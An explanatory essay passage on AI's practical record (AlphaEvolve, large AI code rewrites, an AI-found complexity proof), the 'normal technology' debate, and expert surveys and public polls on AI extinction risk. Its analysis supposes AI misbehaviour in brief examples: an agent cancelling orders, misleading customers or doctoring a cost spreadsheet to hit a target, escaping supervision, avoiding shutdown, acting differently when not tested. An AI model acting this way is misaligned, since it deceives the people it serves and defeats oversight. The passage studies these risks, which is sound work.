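The user provides a description of the problem and an initial program, typically a naive one, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system. The user also provides an evaluator, a program that scores proposed solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a repeating loop in which a language model "mutates" some of the better programs found so far into new ones, the evaluator scores these, and the system keeps the best. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only highly ranked, correct programs go back into the collection the model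 draws from. The system also keeps some variety among them so that the search does not settle on one idea too early.

Google used AlphaEvolve to improve how it assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. If a machine with 10 processor cores and 40 gigabytes of memory takes a job needing 9 cores and 10 gigabytes, the other 30 gigabytes will probably sit idle, because few jobs that need so much memory can run on the one remaining core. AlphaEvolve found a short rule for deciding which machine should take each job. Google DeepMind reported that the rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources, which is worth a lot of money at Google's scale.

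The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) also lists designing circuits and improving compiler-generated code among AlphaEvolve's uses. By May 2026, researchers had adapted AlphaEvolve to speed up a kind of encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Researchers have also used it to establish new limits on how closely a fast method can approximate the best answer to one version of the travelling salesman problem. The approach does not depend on Google, since the open-source system described in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

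People still have to decide what to ask AI for, which can be most of the work. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months finding hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring so that AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. They faced the problem of Wiener's bottle factory on a small scale, and they could solve it because a badly chosen score did no damage and they could try again.

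### Rewriting large programs

Evaluators also help explain two large software projects of 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published in July by the programmer Jarred Sumner, describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude did the work in 11 days. The newsletter Engineer's Codex reported in November that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of this work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

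These projects suited AI unusually well because the old program already showed what the new one should do. A team building something new has no such standard to test against and may not agree on what it wants.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

AI has also changed the theory of hard problems. In late October 2026, OpenAI published a proof, found by one of its models, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true." According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c greater than zero such that every method needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case. If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables would at least double the work.

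In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the exponent for OpenAI's algorithm as roughly n × log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented a separate refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. Both companies also produced proofs that a computer can check.

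None of this makes a delivery route easier to plan. A straightforward way to express route planning as a 3-SAT problem uses one variable for each pairing of a stop with a position in the route, so 20 stops need at least 400 variables. The new algorithm's modest speedup on 400 variables is much too small to make up for having so many. Fortnow notes that the best methods with a guaranteed running time for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n stops, and the refutation does not improve on them.

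The new algorithm doesn't help with practical 3-SAT puzzles either. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it just tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Existing solvers record the cause of each dead end so that they don't repeat it. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never outperform them. These solvers are often very fast, but the MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams warns in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* (2024) that some practical puzzles are still too hard for them.

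The refutation is therefore poor evidence that AI is useful for scheduling, but much better evidence of its general ability, since a model overturned a hypothesis that specialists had relied on since 1999. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of proofs in research papers, and now admits failing to imagine that it would find the proofs itself within five years. People who worry about AI could cite this episode just as well as people who don't.

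### More code, and not much more software

AI has raised the amount of code that programmers write far more than the amount of software they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They combined the developers' public activity with records of their AI use, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. The gains below are cumulative, so the figure for each generation of tools includes the effect of earlier generations.

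| What the researchers measured | Increase |
|---|---|
| Coding activity with autocomplete | 40% |
| Coding activity with interactive agents added | 140% |
| Coding activity with autonomous agents added | 180% |
| Projects, with all three | 50% |
| Software releases, with all three | 30% |

Lines of code are an even worse guide. IT Brew, a trade publication, reported that in the same study, interactive agents led to 741 percent more lines but only 20 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

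They suggest that people have become the bottleneck, because someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and take responsibility for releasing it. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that AI is a poor replacement for the human part of the work. Suppose that AI work (A) and human work (H) have equal weight and both start at 1. The standard formula gives output as (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³) to the power −⅓. If human work stays the same, a 180 percent rise in AI work raises output by 24 percent, and even unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26 percent.

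The equal weights are invented, but any elasticity below 1 produces a ceiling of this kind. The ceiling lasts only while people still do some of the work. If AI learned to review code and choose projects well, the same formula would predict a sudden jump in output, so the small gains so far are weak evidence that future gains will be small. The comparison is also limited by a common problem: developers who adopt new tools early may differ from the rest in ways that matching can't remove.

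The effects on the wider economy are modest too. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not add to US output. The buildout and the accompanying stock market boom together raised GDP by about 0.6 percent.

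These figures measure the effect of companies' spending on buildings and chips and leave out any gain from using the chips, so they don't show how useful AI is. Furman believes that AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, likewise reports small effects on productivity and notes that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The think tank CSIS argues in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that the apparent boom in American productivity disappears after adjusting for how hard firms are working their existing capacity.

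### Why usefulness doesn't show safety

The same property can make a thing both useful and dangerous. An anaesthetic helps a surgeon because it stops a patient from responding, which is also how it can kill. An AI system that is good at finding flaws in software can help a company fix them or a criminal exploit them. So the simplest argument against public fear, that people must be exaggerating the danger because AI is useful, does not hold.

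Usefulness can also increase the danger, because people give more access to systems that work, such as permission to spend a company's money. The gains can feed back into AI development too. AlphaEvolve also found a way to cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by about 1 percent, a tiny step towards the AI-driven acceleration of AI research that worries many people.

People can also doubt the hype and still take the danger seriously. Furman, whose estimates of the economic effect are modest, told the *Harvard Gazette* that AI going rogue would be a problem for every country (Sweet, 2026, *Who'll win AI race?*).

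The record is weakest as a guide to general agents. A route optimiser can only choose an order of stops, so however good it becomes, it can't persuade the manager to change the target or prevent someone from closing the program. If a company tells a general agent to cut delivery costs by a tenth, the agent might plan better routes, but it might also cancel awkward orders, mislead customers about delivery times or change the spreadsheet that records the costs. Nobody can compute a lower bound that shows whether the agent has behaved well.

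Fortnow makes a similar distinction in passing, saying that if P equalled NP and someone found an efficient algorithm, people could optimise almost everything "without the angst of LLMs that might rise up against us". Such an algorithm would be far more powerful than any route planner and would break most of today's encryption, but it would have no goals of its own.

The record supports the hopeful idea that people can benefit greatly from powerful search while keeping it inside a strict procedure. AlphaEvolve contains a general language model, but the model only proposes programs, and a separate evaluator selects which ones to keep. If most valuable work could take this form, society might get many of AI's benefits without handing much over to general agents. However, much of what companies want done has no reliable evaluator, which is a large part of why they are buying agents.

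### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have a much better argument than the one from usefulness. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, because they count electricity and the internet as normal and expect AI to have large effects. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that determines its own future.

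They expect the largest effects to take decades, because a new technology has to pass through several stages. The law-review site Jotwell illustrates these with legal research. A better language model is an invention, a research tool built on it is an innovation, and the technology has spread only once law firms use the tool routinely. A breakthrough in the first stage does little to speed up the last. Many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged whole factories around small motors.

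Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in charge even when AI is far more advanced than it is now. They expect more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI as it takes over tasks. They consider superintelligence, at least as people usually describe it, incoherent. They think it is not yet useful to plan for what comes after the stage they describe, though they do not claim that progress will stop there.

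Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* favours resilience over restraints such as nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands. It calls nonproliferation brittle because everything depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. A government worried about AI-assisted hacking could, for example, help hospitals and power companies repair their software instead of trying to ensure that no hacker ever gets a capable model. CodeEvolve quickly approached AlphaEvolve's results, which supports this argument because a ban on one company's system would not have stopped the method from spreading.

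They also think that drastic restrictions would do serious harm if AI turns out to be normal, partly because concentrating a useful technology in a few hands would make inequality worse. But they warn that if governments don't invest heavily in resilience, they may be forced into harsher measures that work less well.

Their later writing relies heavily on programmers' experience. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide knowledge work into deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI compresses execution, but that better AI alone won't overcome the resistance of the other two stages. The results of Demirer and colleagues fit this argument well. In September 2026, Narayanan wrote that AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies, without the predicted explosion of output or end of software engineering. Narayanan expects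 the same when AI takes over most individual tasks in AI research.

In the September statement, Narayanan also says he thinks the human bottleneck is a good thing, because it gives people regular chances to notice and correct what AI is doing. People could lose those chances if AI self-improvement were fully automated, and Narayanan calls such automation a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. So even the best-known defender of the normal technology view concedes that AI might at some point stop being normal. Narayanan and the people who fear loss of control disagree more about how close that point is, and what would happen beyond it, than about whether it exists.

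### What the critics say

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of these claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can rely on control without alignment. The dispute about speed depends partly on where AI has to spread before it becomes dangerous. AI may take decades to reach every hospital and law firm, but an AI company can adopt its own system as soon as it works. METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before suggests that this has begun, though doubling the pace is still far from explosive progress.

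Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers accept their account of the economy but not their account of safety. This position is consistent, because slow adoption by ordinary businesses does little to prevent a small group from misusing AI, and doesn't show that a company could control a system much more capable than its staff. The studies of programmers are good evidence for the economic claims of the normal technology view but have very little to do with its safety claims.

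The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's division of labour between people and AI leaves out superintelligent systems, which are what the most frightened people fear. The omission does no harm if superintelligence is an incoherent idea, but the argument for concern doesn't require an unlimited mind. Carlsmith's version requires only systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, and AI has already done so in parts of mathematics and programming.

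Another critic, in *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, objects to a future Narayanan described in an interview, in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. People would formally be in control, but if they always took the machine's advice because it was usually better than their own, this would be hard to distinguish from the gradual loss of control in the passage Joy quoted. Whether people keep control depends on whether they can still understand the advice, refuse it and manage without it.

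The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the main predictions about superintelligence each combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go. A sceptic can reject the dates and still accept the direction. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) goes further in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* and doubts that the AI safety debate should centre on an intelligence explosion. He seems right, at least about misuse, since criminals and governments could do great damage with AI that improves at an ordinary pace.

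### What would change the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor say they tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like normal technology. The most useful test is probably what happens inside AI companies. If one of them automates nearly all its research tasks, progress at two or three times the old rate would support Narayanan's expectation, while progress at ten times the old rate would count against it, even if most law firms had hardly changed. In ordinary software, a sharp rise in releases and actual use, without more people to manage them, would suggest that people are becoming less of a bottleneck.

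Evidence about control would matter more than evidence about speed for judging the normal technology view. If an agent escaped supervision at a company that had taken sensible precautions, and people struggled to regain control of it, that would be strong evidence against the view. A failure at a company with no precautions would be much weaker evidence, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect carelessness to cause accidents, as with any technology.

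People who fear unchecked progress should also be willing to change their minds. If the superhuman AI researcher forecast for 2027 hasn't arrived by 2029, the forecasters' methods will deserve much less trust, though the danger might only have been postponed. It would be more reassuring if agents with real money and access worked on long tasks for years without trying to gain power or avoid being switched off. Researchers would also need good reason to believe that the agents would behave just as well when they didn't suspect a test.

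More success in routing, scheduling or chip design would do little to settle the dispute over AI's risks, since both sides expect it. Another year without a catastrophe would not settle much either, because the argument for concern is mainly about systems that don't exist yet. This makes it harder to wait for the facts, because if the normal technology view is right, the evidence for it will build up slowly and without much harm as AI spreads, but if it is wrong, the clearest evidence might be an irreversible accident.

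## Surveys of AI researchers

Many people turn to the opinions of those who build and study AI because there is no decisive evidence about future systems. In surveys, most of these researchers expect AI to do more good than harm, but most also put the chance of catastrophe far above what people would accept in an aircraft. Researchers disagree so widely that people with almost any view can find an expert who shares it.

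### Where the 5 percent comes from

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how headlines in early 2024 reported that AI researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15 percent) took part.

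Respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for the extremely bad outcome was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent. Thirty-eight percent of respondents gave that outcome at least 10 percent.

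About two-thirds of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Most of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely also gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

Grace and colleagues also randomly gave each respondent one of three questions that mention extinction more directly.

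| What might happen | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so a consistent group would have given the narrower question a median no higher than the broader one's, but its median was higher. The difference in answers was smaller than the gap between the medians makes it look. The share of respondents giving at least 10 percent rose only from 47 percent on the broader question to 51 percent on the narrower one, and the median jumped because that share passed one half.

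Wording mattered far more for questions about timing. The respondents' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but didn't give them a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues cite another study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included the odds of other rare events for comparison.

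The median also doesn't show how far apart the researchers are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2 percent for the general extinction question. Five people who answered 0, 1, 5, 20 and 55 percent would have that mean and a median of 5 percent, despite disagreeing widely.

### The people who didn't answer

If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate the field's concern. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, argues in its *FAQ* that this effect was small. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the organisers paid people to take part, and 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it. More persuasively, the median was still 5 percent among people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who are therefore unlikely to have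 taken part to warn others. The survey's funders, including Open Philanthropy, are concerned about existential risk, but it is hard to see how that could have produced this result.

Self-selected audiences can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before a Harvard event on the subject, attendees gave a median answer of about 50 percent to a nearly identical question.

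Earlier surveys found somewhat less concern among researchers or measured it differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a 2019 survey of authors at two leading conferences. About a fifth of the 2,652 people contacted took part, and their median estimate of the probability of extremely bad outcomes was 2 percent. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and their published work was less influential. Grace and colleagues also mention a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, in which 36 percent found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only about 5 percent of that survey's target group took part.

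### An expert panel in 2026

All of these answers predate most of the progress that people now worry about. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results as of October 2025. The most recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The panel includes "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

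The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' estimates, from May and June, of the chance that by 2100 AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2 percent if AI progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. It was 10 percent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030.

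These numbers are not directly comparable with the 5 percent of 2023, because a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity without causing extinction, and people could permanently lose control of their future without mass deaths. The two scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes as well as how fast it gets there, so the fivefold difference does not measure what slowing down would achieve. But forecasters on both sides agreed that fast progress adds to the danger by leaving society less time to adapt.

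The panel also defines experts more broadly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. More than half of these 277 experts were economists or policy researchers. Including them is defensible because whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on governments and markets, which computer scientists don't study. But any difference from the 2023 survey could come from who answered rather than from a change in opinion.

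The same panel also sees large benefits. Its forecasts for rapid progress include a ten-year increase in life expectancy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

### Tools and agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning, and 111 (about 10 percent) took part. Two-thirds of the participants were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and just under a tenth worked in AI safety.

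Field asked respondents how strongly they agreed with nine statements and found two clusters of beliefs. In the cluster Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who expected future AI systems to be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that humans can always switch off an AI that misbehaves and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the other, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

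The clusters match the two sides of the wider argument, one picturing AI as something like a route planner and the other as a general agent.

In the table below, the last three columns give average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
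| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The clusters are overlapping tendencies. Since 43 percent of respondents called the risks overstated and 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have believed both. The three professions also differed little on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, but much more on whether people could simply turn the system off. These averages are rough because the sample included only about ten safety researchers.

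People who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were less likely to see AI as a tool. Only 15 percent of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, thought that people can always turn AI off. Among the rest it was 41 percent. Similarly, 29 percent of those familiar with instrumental convergence expected AI to remain a tool without goals, against 41 percent of the others. Just 21 percent of respondents knew that idea well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who had heard of it at all.)

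Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the research causes some scepticism. That may be right, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers in the sample could account for part of the link between familiarity and worry, since they both know the terms and worry about the risks. Most of them came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study. The correlations are also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with calling the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the answers.

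Field partly tested whether information changes minds by randomly assigning each respondent a short text to read. The texts were passages by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but Field found no significant effect, and Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario had about the same effect as the news article. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, or about 22 for each text, so it could have detected only a large effect. The readings also took only a few minutes, so they were a poor test of how knowing a subject well affects concern.

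The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller, more in-depth project with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the project and could summarise each other's arguments well but still disagreed, so ignorance of the arguments can't explain much of the gap.

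### Researchers and the public

The public is generally more worried than experts. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared 120 authors from leading AI conferences with 400 registered US voters. Both groups rated how likely each of 18 scenarios was "in the next decade or two" and how much impact it would have. The scenarios ranged from loss of privacy to terrorist attacks and human extinction.

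Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and more of them wanted to slow AI down. But the two groups ranked the dangers similarly, rating extinction and similar disasters as less likely than economic or ethical harms but more damaging. Most people in both groups wanted international bodies to manage the risks. Voters were, however, more willing than experts to leave the job to technology companies (about 26 percent versus 15 percent).

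Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell whether the experts are complacent or the voters alarmist. Their sample is also weak evidence of what experts think, because only 120 of the 8,000 people they emailed (1.5 percent) responded.

The gap does appear elsewhere. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public to judge short scenarios from a list of 71. They recruited the experts through their own contacts and by emailing about 450 researchers. On a scale from −100 to +100, experts rated the average risk at 19 and the average benefit at 15, while the public rated them at 35 and −5. The public also thought it more likely that AI will destroy humanity.

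*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about AI that could feel and perceive. The topic is narrow, but the pattern was similar, with two-thirds of the public wanting governments to regulate such systems immediately, compared with 41 percent of researchers.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, reports that 57.5 percent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. The public also expected AI to improve more slowly than the experts did, so expecting faster progress can't explain their greater pessimism. They also gave a lower chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage,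 at 35 percent compared with the median expert's 62 percent.

In the 2023 survey, 55 percent of the researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Yet 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, which suggests that most of them thought some of the risks were real.

### Whose interests, and what a guess is worth

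Most AI researchers earn their living from AI, which may make them reluctant to see it as dangerous. Safety researchers have the opposite incentive, because their jobs depend on other people taking the danger seriously. In Field's sample, people in industry agreed most that the risks are overstated and safety researchers agreed least. Salaries may not explain this difference, since people who fear AI may choose safety work for that reason. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts found a median of at least 5 percent in every group it checked, including industry.

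A more basic problem is that nobody can check the estimates. An airline's accident rate comes from counting accidents and flights, but there is no record of civilisations building superintelligence from which to calculate a survival rate. The researchers' 5 percent is the median of their guesses, and a larger sample would measure that median more precisely without bringing it closer to the truth. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but not errors that everyone shares.

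AI researchers have made some large forecasting errors as a group. In 2023 they expected AI to produce publishable mathematical theorems about 20 years after it wrote a bestselling novel, which put the theorems in the 2040s at the earliest. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis found by one of their models. In spring 2026, the median forecast among LEAP's experts was that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours.

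Some short-term forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that one group of forecasters was mostly right about that year's scores on tests of AI research skills. Three-quarters of the group gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance.

Short-term accuracy doesn't show whose forecasts about extinction to trust. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, the median AI expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later compared forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate.

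AI Impacts treats its figures as rough estimates. It mainly claims that they disprove the common and comforting assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The surveys are good enough to support that claim, but not to establish whether the risk is 0.4 percent or 10 percent. Even 0.4 percent is tens of thousands of times the accident rate that Price proposed as a standard.

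## Opinion polls: how many people are afraid, and of what

Depending on the poll, 73, 63 or 27 percent of Americans feared in 2026 that AI could end humanity. Much of the difference comes from how the questions were worded, so none of these figures means much without the question behind it.

### Three polls about the end of humanity

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults. The lowest comes from a survey for the online magazine The Argument, reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The middle figure comes from a poll that the London firm Public First conducted for the news organisation Politico, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

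| Poll | Who answered | What they judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | US adults nationwide | How concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults, online | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
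| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered US voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent, as the median AI researcher did in 2023. They could honestly say they are "very concerned", since 5 percent is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. They could also call the risk moderate or significant, because those words have no fixed numerical meaning. But they would not call extinction likely, so the same opinion counts as fear in two of the polls but not in the third.

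Quinnipiac's question was also easier to agree with, because "could potentially" hedges twice and something can threaten human survival without ending it. Timing may explain part of the gap too, because both September polls followed new warnings from inside the AI industry, while The Argument's poll was more than three months older. Sampling error explains almost none of it, since the highest and lowest figures are 46 points apart and Politico's poll has a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

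Headlines can widen the gap further. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes the Politico poll, which asked how big the risk is, not how people feel about it. In the spring, the polling firm YouGov asked 1,099 adult citizens about their feelings and let them choose as many words as they liked from a list. 54 percent chose "cautious", 47 percent "concerned", 23 percent "scared" and 23 percent "hopeful" (YouGov, 2026). Fear may have grown by September, but people can believe in a moderate risk without being terrified of it.

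### How the form of a question changes the answer

In a 2023 YouGov poll about threats to humanity, 44 percent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out the human race. But 62 percent said the same of an act of God and 25 percent of an alien invasion, and one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes listed. Some of the 44 percent were therefore probably people who tend to agree that any disaster a pollster suggests might happen.

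In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities tried to replicate YouGov's early results with an online poll of 2,444 adults, which it adjusted to match the population. It estimated that 9 percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty. When asked which threat was most likely to cause extinction, only about 4 percent picked AI.

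That last figure probably understates the fear, because someone who ranks nuclear war first might rank AI a close second. YouGov (2025) let people name up to three likely causes of extinction, and 55 percent named nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic.

Leaving out a "not sure" option pushes people towards an opinion they may hardly hold. In March 2026, 70 percent of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) said AI would reduce the number of jobs, and 5 percent gave no opinion. Within days, YouGov asked nearly the same question with "not sure" among the answers, and 64 percent expected fewer jobs while 18 percent were not sure. Among people with an opinion, YouGov's respondents were slightly more pessimistic, with 78 percent expecting fewer jobs against 74 percent of Quinnipiac's, even though YouGov's overall figure was lower.

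Offering a middle option can change the results even more. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34 percent expected more good than harm. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July that let people say the positive and negative effects would be equal. Thirty-five percent chose that answer, 39 percent chose negative, and 18 percent chose positive, so pessimists were a minority. The comparison is loose because Annenberg asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years, not on people's daily lives.

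How pollsters find their respondents also matters. The Annenberg centre uses a probability-based panel, recruited at random from the population. YouGov surveys volunteers and weights their answers to resemble the population. Weighting can correct for too few old people or too many graduates, but not for people who click at random to collect a reward. Random clicking inflates rare answers most, which is a reason to be wary of the 17 percent in Politico's online poll who thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity. The methods agree fairly well on common opinions. YouGov found that 64 percent expected fewer jobs, close to the 71 percent that Pew Research Center found a few months later with a probability-based panel.

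### The trend since 2021

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare, because most surveys capture a single moment. Pew Research Center has the longest consistent series on general concern. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026. The table shows the percentage in each year who were more concerned than excited.

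| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Chatbots reached a mass audience around that time, and the one-sentence statement on extinction made headlines. An annual poll can't separate their effects. More surprisingly, the total has moved little since then, even though AI has become much more capable.

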